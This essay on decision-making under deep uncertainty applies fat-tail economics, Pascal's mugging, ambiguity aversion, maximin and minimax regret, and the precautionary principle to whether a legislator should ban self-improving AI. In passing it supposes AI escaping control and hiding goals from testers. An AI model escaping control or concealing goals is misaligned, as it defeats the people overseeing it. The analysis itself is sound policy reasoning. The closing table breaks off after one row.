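People see too few disasters to learn how rare the worst ones are, so the estimated distribution of losses has a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data is enough to eliminate the fat tail.

An extra dollar matters more to someone who has little. Weitzman makes the common assumption that its value is C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ, as in Jones's model, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 2, a person whose consumption dropped to a tenth of today's level would value an extra dollar 100 times as much as she does now. As C approaches zero, that value rises without limit, and if γ is above 1, well-being falls without limit.

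Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an infinite average. If γ is 2 and n + k is 10, a fall to a ten-billionth of a ten-billionth of today's consumption is about 1,000 times less likely than a fall to a ten-billionth, but it makes an extra dollar 10^20 times more valuable. For large enough falls, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, whatever n and k are. The expected loss is then infinite, so people should apparently give up almost everything they have to make the danger slightly smaller.

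Evidence about likely outcomes does little to establish the probability of extreme ones. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares a fat-tailed distribution with a bell curve for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. But the chance of more than 10°C is 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the bell curve.

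Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that at their worst might be comparable to climate change, though in 2009 he considered climate change more worrying. He was less concerned about asteroids, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the probability of a large impact very low. Self-improving AI has no record of past cases, so by that standard it is more like climate change than an asteroid.

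### Capping the loss

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He removed it by setting a floor under consumption, which he tied to a figure like the value of a statistical life but for civilization as a whole. Call this figure V, measured in multiples of a person's consumption, and let q be the probability of a catastrophe that ends all life. If γ is 2, the share of consumption people should pay to remove the danger is

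q × V/(1 + q × V).

In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5 percent and V is 1,000, so people should pay 83 percent of their consumption. If V were 100, which is close to ordinary estimates for a single life, they should pay 33 percent. He accepted that nobody knows the right value of V for a civilization.

The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and people could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, they should pay however small the chance of a collision, even far below one in a googol (10^100). Nordhaus thinks societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be very expensive.

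He also shows that a fat tail isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite, because probabilities can still fall faster than the harm grows. To estimate how fast they fall, he used declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that the theorem applies only if γ is at least 4, which is higher than most estimates of people's aversion to risk. But his draft seems to confuse two ways of measuring the tail. On the measure he estimated, the minimum γ appears to be about 3 for the tail he assumes, and about 2.4 for the tail he found among the very worst declines. The economist Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the usual range for γ at 1.5 to 4, so the data don't rule the theorem out, and national slumps are also poor evidence about human extinction.

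Nordhaus's stronger objection is that the theorem doesn't include a policy. An infinite expected loss gives people a reason to act only if they can reduce it. If the ban in the opening example prevented losses of up to 1,000 units but had no effect on larger ones, its benefit would be 0.4 units, however many rows the table had.

Pindyck keeps the fat tail and limits how valuable an extra dollar can become. He compares two distributions of future warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, and assumes consumption falls as temperature rises. With γ at 2, his formulas give the following averages for the value of an extra dollar, where 1 is its value today.

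| Value stops rising once consumption has fallen by | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 12 | 12 |
| 99 percent | 63 | 13 |
| 99.9 percent | 298 | 13 |
| No limit | Infinite | 13 |

With the strictest limit, the thin-tailed distribution gives slightly more reason to act than the fat-tailed one (12.5 against 11.9 before rounding). Pindyck concludes that a fat tail doesn't determine policy by itself. But the table also supports Weitzman, because moving the limit from 90 to 99.9 percent multiplies the fat-tailed answer by 25. The choice of limit also changes the decision in the opening example. The legislator rejects the ban if she counts no loss as worse than 1,000 units, since the expected loss is then about 0.4 units. Raising the limit to 10 billion units brings the expected loss to about 1.1 units, and she accepts the ban.

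She cannot determine by measurement which cap is right. Corey Dethier, a philosopher of science, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities a government should consider at all.

Limited budgets also restrict how much people can pay to avoid any one catastrophe. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes and supposes that people would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid any one of them if it were the only threat. They can't spend 120 percent of GDP, so they would have to pay less for each. A legislator who would accept a very expensive ban because the worst case is so bad should therefore ask how much would be left to guard against engineered viruses and nuclear terrorism.

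### Pascal's mugging

Even a very unlikely finite loss can dominate an expected-value calculation if it is large enough. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep this promise. His expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

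Pascal's wager about God involves an infinite reward, and Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity. The mugger assures him that his own powers are finite. If Pascal had been more skeptical, the mugger could have promised a larger reward.

One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal himself says earlier in the dialogue that he sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would return 2,000 times as much. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger doesn't dispute this. If Pascal's trust falls faster than the promises grow, a larger promise can't help the mugger, just as extra rows hardly matter when each loss is a hundredth as likely as the last. But Pascal needs a reason why his trust should keep falling that fast, however large the promise is.

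In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how much this would protect him. When a probability is as small as one in 10 quadrillion, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate itself, as it did for the expert's one-in-a-billion disaster.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, arguing from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it. This version is closer to the debate about AI, because a future with trillions of people is a serious possibility.

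### Fanaticism and its alternatives

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance, however tiny, of a vast enough good outweighs a guaranteed modest one. Most people find this view absurd, but it is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong.

A version of the argument in Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* starts with a person who is certain to gain 1 unit. Someone offers her a 99 percent chance of 10 units instead, and she accepts. She can then trade that for about a 98 percent chance of 100 units, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers her chance of winning by only 1 percent of its current value, so each looks good. After about 2,060 trades, she has given up a certain gain for a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize.

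She could accept this result, and Beckstead and Thomas would call her choice reckless. She could refuse one of the exchanges, which they call timid because she would be giving up a prize ten times as large to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. Or she could say that each exchange is an improvement but that the last position isn't better than the first, which would make it hard to rank her options. A critic might answer that refusing isn't timid once the prizes exceed anything a person could care about. But she would still have to choose where to stop, and if she accepted the 500th exchange but refused the 501st, she would be treating two very similar offers differently.

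Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments is that avoiding fanaticism can make a choice depend on events it can't affect. If a person avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how good the world can be, the value of saving another life depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. To decide how much risk to take to save that life, she might need to know how many happy people lived in an ancient civilization, or live on distant planets.

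The main objection to Wilkinson's view is that it would require Pascal to pay the mugger. Someone who held this view could also never finish adding rows to the opening table. His vote on the ban would depend on the least likely disaster he had thought of so far, and a colleague could always change it by describing one that was less likely but sufficiently worse.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a threshold under which Pascal would keep his wallet. The naturalist Buffon had suggested 1 in 10,000 in the 18th century. In the opening example, the ban fails under Buffon's threshold, which leaves four rows and an expected loss of 0.4 units, but passes under Monton's, which leaves 15 rows and an expected loss of 1.5 units. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of cap. Weitzman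 considers such cutoffs arbitrary because a small, uncertain probability is not zero.

The most serious difficulty with ignoring risks below a threshold is that people can divide a large risk into small ones. Suppose regulators ignore any risk below 1 in a million, and companies carry out 10,000 training runs that each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulators would ignore every run, although together the runs carry a risk of about 0.5 percent. A defender of the threshold could say that regulators should add up the runs' risks first, but they would then need a rule for which risks to group together. If they added up every risk anyone ever takes, hardly any would be small enough to ignore.

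### Whether the case for a ban is a mugging

Some arguments for banning self-improving AI have the form of a mugging. Suppose a campaigner says a ban would lower the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, but that extinction would prevent 310 trillion future lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.1 sextillion (3.1 × 10^21). A billionth of that is $3.1 trillion, which equals the cost of the cheaper ban. If he doubles the number of future lives, the ban is worth twice its cost. No study of AI could distinguish a reduction of one in a billion from no reduction, or from an increase of the same size, so the argument depends almost entirely on how many future lives he imagines.

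If a ban would lower the risk by one percentage point, and the legislator counts only the 340 million people living in the United States, the benefit is $34 trillion, 11 times the ban's cost. This reduction in risk is ten million times as large as the campaigner's. The mugging objection doesn't apply, because the argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability or on counting future people.

Many cases lie between these two, and the break-even test shows whose lives the legislator has to count in each. If the cheaper ban reduces the risk by more than about 1 in 1,100, she can justify it by counting only living Americans. If it reduces the risk by more than about 1 in 26,000, she can justify it by counting all 8.2 billion people now alive, with each life valued at the same $10 million. She needs to count people who don't exist yet only if the reduction is smaller than that.

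The published estimates mostly don't require such small probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, so a ban would have to remove about a quarter of that danger to lower the risk by 1 in 1,100. Whether it could is uncertain, but that is an ordinary question about how well a policy works. Pindyck argues similarly about the climate that people don't need a theory of fat tails to justify acting on a threat that is nearly existential, "not totally improbable", and within their power to reduce.

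A skeptic could answer that the mugger's claim is suspicious because Pascal has no evidence for it, not because the probability is small. An invented risk of 1 percent is as unsupported as an invented risk of one in a billion. This is a good reason to reject an estimate that has no evidence behind it. But a legislator can examine the reasons for a 1 percent estimate and look for tests that would change it, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word.

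The chance that one person will decide whether a ban passes is a separate matter, and it may be small for a campaigner or a single member of Congress. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such cases to voting, which people don't usually regard as giving in to a mugger. Each voter is unlikely to change the result, but the result will certainly affect people. Likewise, a legislator with a small chance of casting the deciding vote can still ask whether the ban as a whole is worth its cost.

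The mugging objection becomes relevant again if supporters of a ban fail to show that the risk is substantial and then say that this doesn't matter because so much is at stake. A legislator who accepted that argument would have no way to reject the next speaker who warned of a less likely but larger disaster.

### Extreme outcomes on both sides

That next speaker might oppose the ban. In Pascal's case, a passer-by could warn him that he will lose 1,000 quadrillion happy days if he pays the mugger. If Pascal finds the warning as believable as the promise, the two cancel out and he should keep his wallet. If he finds one slightly more believable than the other, his choice depends on that small difference.

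A ban could also lead to extreme losses. It might become permanent and prevent a flourishing future that only advanced AI could bring about. If trillions of possible lives count in favor of preventing extinction, the lives that a permanent ban would prevent must count against the ban. Enforcing the ban might also produce a repressive order that nobody could overthrow and that could harm everyone born under it for as long as humanity lasted. AI could also put a few people in permanent control, so only the ban's net effect on the chance of repression counts. Weitzman raised the same problem about the climate, asking how to compare the fat tail of warming with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

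Suppose the ban in the opening example could also cause losses, each as large as one in the table but half as likely. Each row for AI adds 0.1 to the ban's benefit, and each row for the ban subtracts 0.05. If the legislator pairs each row for AI with one for the ban, every pair adds 0.05, and after more than 20 pairs the ban is worth its cost. If she continues forever, the benefit is infinite.

But if she takes three of the ban's rows for each one of AI's, every group subtracts 0.05, and the total falls without limit. Both orders eventually include every row. When both sides are unbounded, the total depends on the order in which she adds the rows, so expected value gives no answer. Naming a bigger disaster doesn't help, because both sides already have losses of every size.

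A cap makes the totals finite, but the decision may still depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. In the paired example, the ban gets better with each row because its extreme losses are half as likely as AI's, but it would get worse if they were twice as likely as AI's. For the largest losses, the decision-maker would have to know whether a chance is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 20 billion.

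She can do better by looking at extreme outcomes whose probabilities are large enough to discuss. If she regards them as equally bad, and far worse than the ban's ordinary costs, she can add up the changes in their probabilities. Bostrom has proposed a similar rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe. Suppose a ban lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, raises the risk of permanent repression by 0.2 points, and adds a 0.3-point chance that humanity never gets the benefits of safe AI. The total risk falls by half a point, which favors the ban.

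This result depends on treating the three outcomes as equally bad. If she thought permanent repression was five times as bad as extinction, it would count for 1 point instead of 0.2, and the ban would do more harm than good. Counting only people now alive limits the losses on both sides, but they can still be large. If advanced AI would let each of these people live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, a permanent ban could deprive each of them of more than 1,300 years of life.

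## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

To add up changes in the risks of extinction, repression and lost benefits, a legislator needs a probability for each, but she may not trust any of the figures she has. Estimates of the danger from AI run from about 0.1 percent to 75 percent. She could pick one number and calculate with it, or admit that she has only a range and use a decision rule made for ranges. Decision theorists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether using such a rule is rational.

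### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if the next ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. She then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg reported that people very often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the two bets with known probabilities, one third and two thirds.

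No probabilities fit these answers, even though they look cautious and sensible. Someone who prefers to bet on red seems to think red is more likely than black. But if the same person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they seem to think black is more likely than red, since yellow is part of both bets.

As in Allais's choices, people change their ranking of two options when a part common to both changes. The statistician Leonard Savage had ruled this out with an axiom he called the sure-thing principle. He proved that anyone who obeys it and his other axioms acts as if she assigned each event a single probability. On his view, a legislator who says she can't put a number on the danger of AI should ask herself what odds she would accept in a bet on it.

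Ellsberg tried his examples on leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself broke them and, on reflection, wanted to keep his answers.

Ellsberg thought these people were bothered by the quality of their information, which he called its ambiguity. Ambiguity is high when evidence is scanty, unreliable or contradictory, or when people's expectations differ widely. He gave the results of research and development as an example, and all these conditions hold for self-improving AI.

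Ellsberg also imagined a follower of Savage objecting that a person's best estimate already weights the bad possibilities by how likely she thinks they are, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. The person might answer that she would bet pennies on her estimate, but that when a lot is at stake she also wants to know how badly things could go if it is wrong.

Another explanation is that people suspect a trick. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that someone who offers a bet usually has an advantage, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is a sensible habit, and one that a person who assigns a single probability to each outcome could follow. A legislator may have reason for the same suspicion because some of her information comes from companies with money at stake, though the laws of nature are not rigged against her.

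### One probability or many

Those who reject Savage's view often represent a belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion that fits the evidence. The legislator's set might contain estimates of the danger from 5 to 60 percent. She is confident only of what all the members accept, for instance that the danger is above 1 percent.

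The main argument for using sets of probabilities is that the evidence rarely supports an exact number. Someone might put the chance of more than four degrees of global warming by 2080 at 0.75 but would struggle to explain why it isn't 0.7497. Sets also distinguish being undecided from thinking two options equally good. A legislator who thought a ban exactly as good as its alternative would choose the ban if it became slightly cheaper, but one who is undecided because her committee is split would stay undecided even if the ban cost a few million dollars less.

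Whether this makes Ellsberg's choices rational is still disputed. In *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007), Katie Steele argues that sets of probabilities can make the choices permissible, provided the person has no single probability, rather than having one she is unsure of. But when the probabilities in the set favor different options, the person needs a further rule to choose between them, and each of the proposed rules has a serious defect.

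### Three policies, two possibilities

The rules are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose self-improving AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous, and the legislator can allow it, require staged release (each new system goes to a few users and spreads only after it passes tests), or ban it. The payoffs are invented and measured in units of equal value.

| Policy | If AI is benign | If AI is dangerous |
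|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −300 |
| Staged release | +70 | −60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

In this table, the cost of the ban is the 100 units people miss out on if AI is benign. The table also assumes that the ban works perfectly.

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected value of allowing it is 100 − 400p and that of staging it is 70 − 130p. A legislator who goes by expected value should allow AI if p is below 11 percent, stage it if p is between 11 and 54 percent, and ban it if p is higher. But her estimate of p ranges from 5 to 60 percent, so any of the three could be the right choice.

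Knowing nothing about the probabilities, she might treat both possibilities as equally likely. This is the principle of insufficient reason, and it favors staging, which is worth 5 at a probability of 50 percent. But suppose she notices that AI could be dangerous in two ways, by escaping control or by helping a few people seize it. With three equally likely possibilities, two of them dangerous, p becomes two thirds and staging is worth about −17. She should now choose the ban, even though she has only described AI in more detail and learned nothing new about it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an essay by Sunstein, calls the principle "essentially arbitrary".

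According to the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), nearly everyone agrees that she should discard any policy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. She would discard a clumsy staging scheme that yielded 60 or −80, because the scheme in the table does better in both cases. But all three policies in the table survive this test, and beyond it there are only reasonable ways to choose, with no single best one. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

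### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, she chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The worst results are −300, −60 and 0, so she chooses the ban.

But anyone who follows maximin must also ignore how much they give up. If staging yielded 70 million units instead of 70 when AI was benign, and lost the same 60 when it was dangerous, maximin would still require the ban. A review of climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), finds that decisions made this way are often too conservative.

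Maximin also depends heavily on which worst cases she lists. The ban has the best worst case here only because its payoff in the table is zero whatever happens. Its payoff could fall below zero if research moved to a careless rival or the agency enforcing the ban became a tool of repression. If the ban's worst case were −100, staging would have the best worst case, at −60, and opponents of a ban could use maximin to argue for staging instead.

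A legislator who uses minimax regret instead asks how much better she could have done had she known the truth. If AI is benign, the best policy is to allow it, which yields 100. If it is dangerous, the best policy is to ban it, which yields 0. A policy's regret in each case is the difference between the best policy's value and its own.

| Policy | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
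|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Staged release | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

She chooses staging because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. It isn't the best policy in either case, but it is never very far from the best. People sometimes confuse this rule, minimax regret, with maximin, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but the two agree only in special cases. Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss, so a ban can be a serious mistake.

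Economists have used the rule for climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) starts from 100 differently built models of the climate and the economy and finds the best policy under each, averaging over uncertain numbers within each model. It then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, rather than averaging across them, because experts can't agree on how likely each model is to be right. As the title indicates, accounting for model uncertainty this way favors faster cuts in emissions.

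The weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose Congress could also fund a crash program of defenses against dangerous AI, which would lose 20 units if AI is benign and gain 60 if AI is dangerous. The best possible result in the dangerous case rises from 0 to 60. Staging's largest regret therefore rises to 120, the new program's is also 120, and the ban's is still 100. The legislator should now choose the ban, though the payoffs of staging and the ban haven't changed and she doesn't want the new program. An opponent of staging could therefore win the vote by proposing the program as an amendment, even if everyone rejects it.

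Defenders of the rule might say that a new option reveals what people would be missing. Even so, a legislator who uses the rule should check whether her choice stays the same when she adds or removes plausible options.

### Rules that use a range

Maximin and minimax regret ignore probabilities, so they discard whatever a policymaker does know about how likely each outcome is. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, maxmin expected utility, for people whose beliefs are a set of probabilities rather than a single one. The policymaker calculates each policy's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

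| Policy | Lowest expected value if p is 5 to 30 percent | Lowest expected value if p is 5 to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | −20 | −140 |
| Staged release | 31 | −8 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

With the narrower range she chooses staging, and with the wider one she chooses the ban. The lower end of the range has no effect, because in this table the expected value of allowing AI or staging it is always lowest at the highest probability of danger. Under the rule, she therefore calculates as if the most worried member of her committee were right.

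Her choice then depends on whose estimates she includes. If her range ran from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, the medians of the skeptical and worried groups that debated AI risk, she would choose staging. If she added the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, she would switch to the ban, however many skeptics she also consulted. So she has to justify the upper end of the range, which may be as hard as justifying a single probability.

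Ellsberg's own rule is less severe. It takes a weighted average of the expected value on the decision-maker's best estimate and the lowest expected value in her range, giving the best estimate more weight the more she trusts it. Suppose her best estimate is 20 percent and her range is still 5 to 60 percent. Staging is worth 44 on the best estimate and −8 at worst. If c is the weight on the best estimate, staging scores 44c − 8(1 − c), which is above zero when c exceeds about 15 percent. She would choose the ban only if she had very little confidence in her estimate.

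Ellsberg warned that this kind of caution tends to favor familiar practices, "even perhaps at high risk", because people think they know the odds of what they already do. With self-improving AI, it isn't obvious which policy is the familiar one. A ban would be new, since companies are normally allowed to do research. But people still do most AI research, so fully automating it would be new too.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested another compromise in 1951. She gives the worst result a weight of α, which expresses her pessimism, and the best result a weight of 1 − α. For the payoffs in the table, allowing AI scores 100 − 400α and staging scores 70 − 130α. These are the expected-value formulas with α in place of p, so the thresholds are again 11 and 54 percent. Instead of estimating how likely danger is, she has to choose how pessimistic to be, and she could not base that choice on evidence.

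Hurwicz's rule also applies to expected values across a range of probabilities. For a range of 5 to 60 percent, staging is the best policy for any α from about 11 to 89 percent, so moderate pessimists and moderate optimists can agree on it.

The main defect of Hurwicz's rule is that it counts only the best and worst results. Suppose one safety program works in 99 of 100 scenarios and another works in only one. If success is equally good and failure equally bad under both programs, the rule ranks them as equal. Ellsberg pointed out that the rule couldn't explain how people bet on his urn, because every bet there has the same best and worst result.

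### Giving each estimate its own weight

Maxmin expected utility can let one extreme estimate determine a decision-maker's choice, even if she finds that estimate barely credible. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a model of smooth ambiguity aversion that avoids this. In their model, she weights each probability in her set by how credible she finds it, calculates each policy's expected value under each probability, and averages the results, counting low values more heavily than high ones.

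Suppose she is 95 percent confident that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is 60 percent. Allowing AI is worth 80 under the first estimate and −140 under the second, while staging is worth 63.5 and −8. Weighted by her confidence in each estimate, allowing AI averages 69 and staging about 60, so on expected value she should allow AI.

If she counts every negative value k times, allowing AI scores 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 140k, or 76 − 7k, and staging scores about 60.3 − 0.4k. (The model uses a smooth curve, but a multiplier shows the effect.) Staging is better than allowing AI once k is above about 2.4, while the ban, which scores zero, is better than staging only if k is above about 150. So with a moderate dislike of ambiguity, she would stage AI rather than allow it. Under maxmin expected utility, applied to the same two estimates, she would choose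 the ban.

The model requires her to supply weights for her estimates, so it doesn't help her if she can't. If she can, a follower of Savage would point out that she already has a single probability, here 7.75 percent, and would ask why she doesn't use it.

### Evidence and a series of votes

Sets of probabilities also cause trouble when new evidence arrives. If the evidence were four times as likely to appear when AI is dangerous as when it is benign, a range of 5 to 60 percent would become about 17 to 86 percent. But a legislator who claims to know nothing, and whose range is 0 to 100 percent, would still have that range afterward, whatever the evidence was. Philosophers call this belief inertia. One response, from Susanna Rinard, is that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. In a debate about AI, a person who takes "nobody can know" literally can't learn from a test, a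 forecast or an accident, so the position isn't neutral.

Evidence can even make a precise belief vague. The philosopher Roger White imagines a person who knows nothing about whether a certain statement is true. Somebody paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, the statement or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the statement is true. Before the toss she gave heads a probability of one half, but now that probability is as vague as her opinion of the statement. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up.

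This is called dilation, and critics think it shows a flaw in using sets of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that each member of the committee has updated sensibly but drawn a different conclusion from the toss. But someone who uses a single probability can never expect free information to make a decision worse, and dilation casts doubt on whether the same is true for people who use sets.

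Adam Elga, another philosopher, raised a problem about decisions made one after another. Someone offers two bets in turn on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But a person who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value refuses both, because each has a possible expected loss of $10.

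A legislature that votes on one bill at a time could make this mistake. It might reject a measure that does more good than harm only if AI is dangerous, and then reject another that does so only if AI is benign, although passing both would be sure to do more good than harm. Elga concluded that rational people must assign a single probability to each claim. He later accepted that at least one rule for choosing with a set of probabilities forbids refusing both bets, though its critics say it gives odd advice in other cases. A legislator who uses a range of probabilities can avoid the mistake in practice by judging related bills together.

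### The precautionary principle

When probabilities can't be trusted, lawyers and diplomats have the precautionary principle. Its weak form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off action against a serious threat. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which calls for "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. The weak form is hard to disagree with, but a legislator could satisfy it with a ban, staged release or a large program of safety research, so it doesn't settle which one to choose.

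*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, applies the principle to human extinction from AI. It argues that the right to life, which international law protects, obliges states to regulate AI before the evidence is conclusive, because by then it may be too late. The argument doesn't go as far as a ban, and the article describes the benefits of AI as "too great for us to forgo".

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires much more. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes it as placing the burden of proof on people who create a potential risk, and requiring governments to regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A Philippine court came close to this position when it stopped farmers from growing Golden Rice until someone proved it safe.

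Sunstein objects that there are risks on every side. A legislator who bans self-improving AI risks the deaths of patients whose treatments arrive late, and one who allows it risks a catastrophe. Nobody can prove either course safe. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* concludes that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all". In practice, people avoid this paralysis by looking at only one set of risks, so a supporter of a ban can demand proof that AI is safe while an opponent demands proof that the ban is safe.

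### Narrower versions and the ban

Several writers have tried to rescue the principle by limiting when it applies. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based his version on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* illustrates it with Gardiner's example of two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

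Precaution is justified on this view if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities and care little about gaining more than they can be sure of, and if the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

A ban on self-improving AI probably meets some of these conditions. The probabilities are unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and the break-ins of 2026 and the forecasts of AI researchers make the threat at least credible. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because a dying patient would mind waiting for medical breakthroughs even if a healthy and prosperous person might not.

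The answer also depends on what the law forbids. If it only stopped systems from changing their own goals and shutdown controls, people would lose little they care about, and Gardiner's argument would support it. A ban on automated research would delay some benefits, and people would give up the most under a ban on every system above a given ability, so the argument gets weaker as the ban gets broader. It also requires that the ban have no unacceptable outcomes of its own, such as permanent repression.

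When the gains are small, his version adds less than it might seem to. If benign AI were worth only 1 unit when allowed and 0.7 when staged, with the same losses as before, a legislator using expected value would choose the ban whenever the probability of danger was above about 1.2 percent. The two approaches differ mainly when the probability is lower than that, or when she can't say whether it is.

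Sunstein has proposed that when officials face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities, it may make sense for them to find the worst cases and remove them. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers this rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive in four situations. The first is when the worst case is fairly likely, and the second is when it is bad enough to matter even if it is very improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support the rule in both. The third is when the distribution has a fat tail, and the fourth is true uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. In the third and fourth, he sees difficulties if removing the danger costs a great deal or eliminates very large gains. A broad ban on self-improving AI could do both.

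In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis by requiring precautions to be proportional. A version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also condemn it, and policymakers should prefer the least costly of the measures that would work.

To be consistent, the precautionary principle must apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of AI and the dangers of a ban. If a merely possible route from AI to extinction is enough to justify a ban, then a merely possible route from the ban to extinction, perhaps through a war over its enforcement, is enough to reject it. Supporters of the ban could require stronger evidence, such as observed behavior and a worked-out mechanism, but they would then have to show that only the case against AI meets this standard. If the principle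 covers only catastrophes, delays to new medicines would not rule out the ban, though they would still count against it.

The efficiency requirement is harder for a ban to meet. If staged release, or Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, would prevent the catastrophe as reliably, it should come first because people would lose less. Supporters of a ban must therefore show that these milder measures would probably fail. They may be able to, since testers have trouble detecting hidden goals, but they would need evidence about testing and could not rely on caution alone.

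Writing a probability into the principle, for example by requiring precautions whenever the danger exceeds 1 percent, doesn't help. If people can't confidently place the probability above or below the threshold, they can't confidently apply the principle. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this point about whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer.

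### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed another approach at RAND, called robust decision making. Its aim, according to Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), is to make better decisions rather than better predictions. An analyst starts with the policies, rather than with a forecast as analysts normally do. She tests each policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and looks for what the futures where it fails have in common. She can then change the policy to fix that weakness and test it again.

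The legislator could try a small version with the three policies. In the payoff table, staged release prevents 80 percent of the damage from dangerous AI, reducing the loss from 300 to 60. That figure is a guess about how good testers are, so she could also try 50 and 20 percent, which give losses of 150 and 240. Combining each of the three figures with probabilities of danger of 5, 20, 40 and 60 percent gives 12 scenarios. She could count a policy as failing if its expected value is more than 50 units below that of the best policy in the same scenario. The table lists the policies that fail.

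| Damage that staging prevents | Danger 5 percent | Danger 20 percent | Danger 40 percent | Danger 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Ban | None | Allow, staging | Allow, staging |
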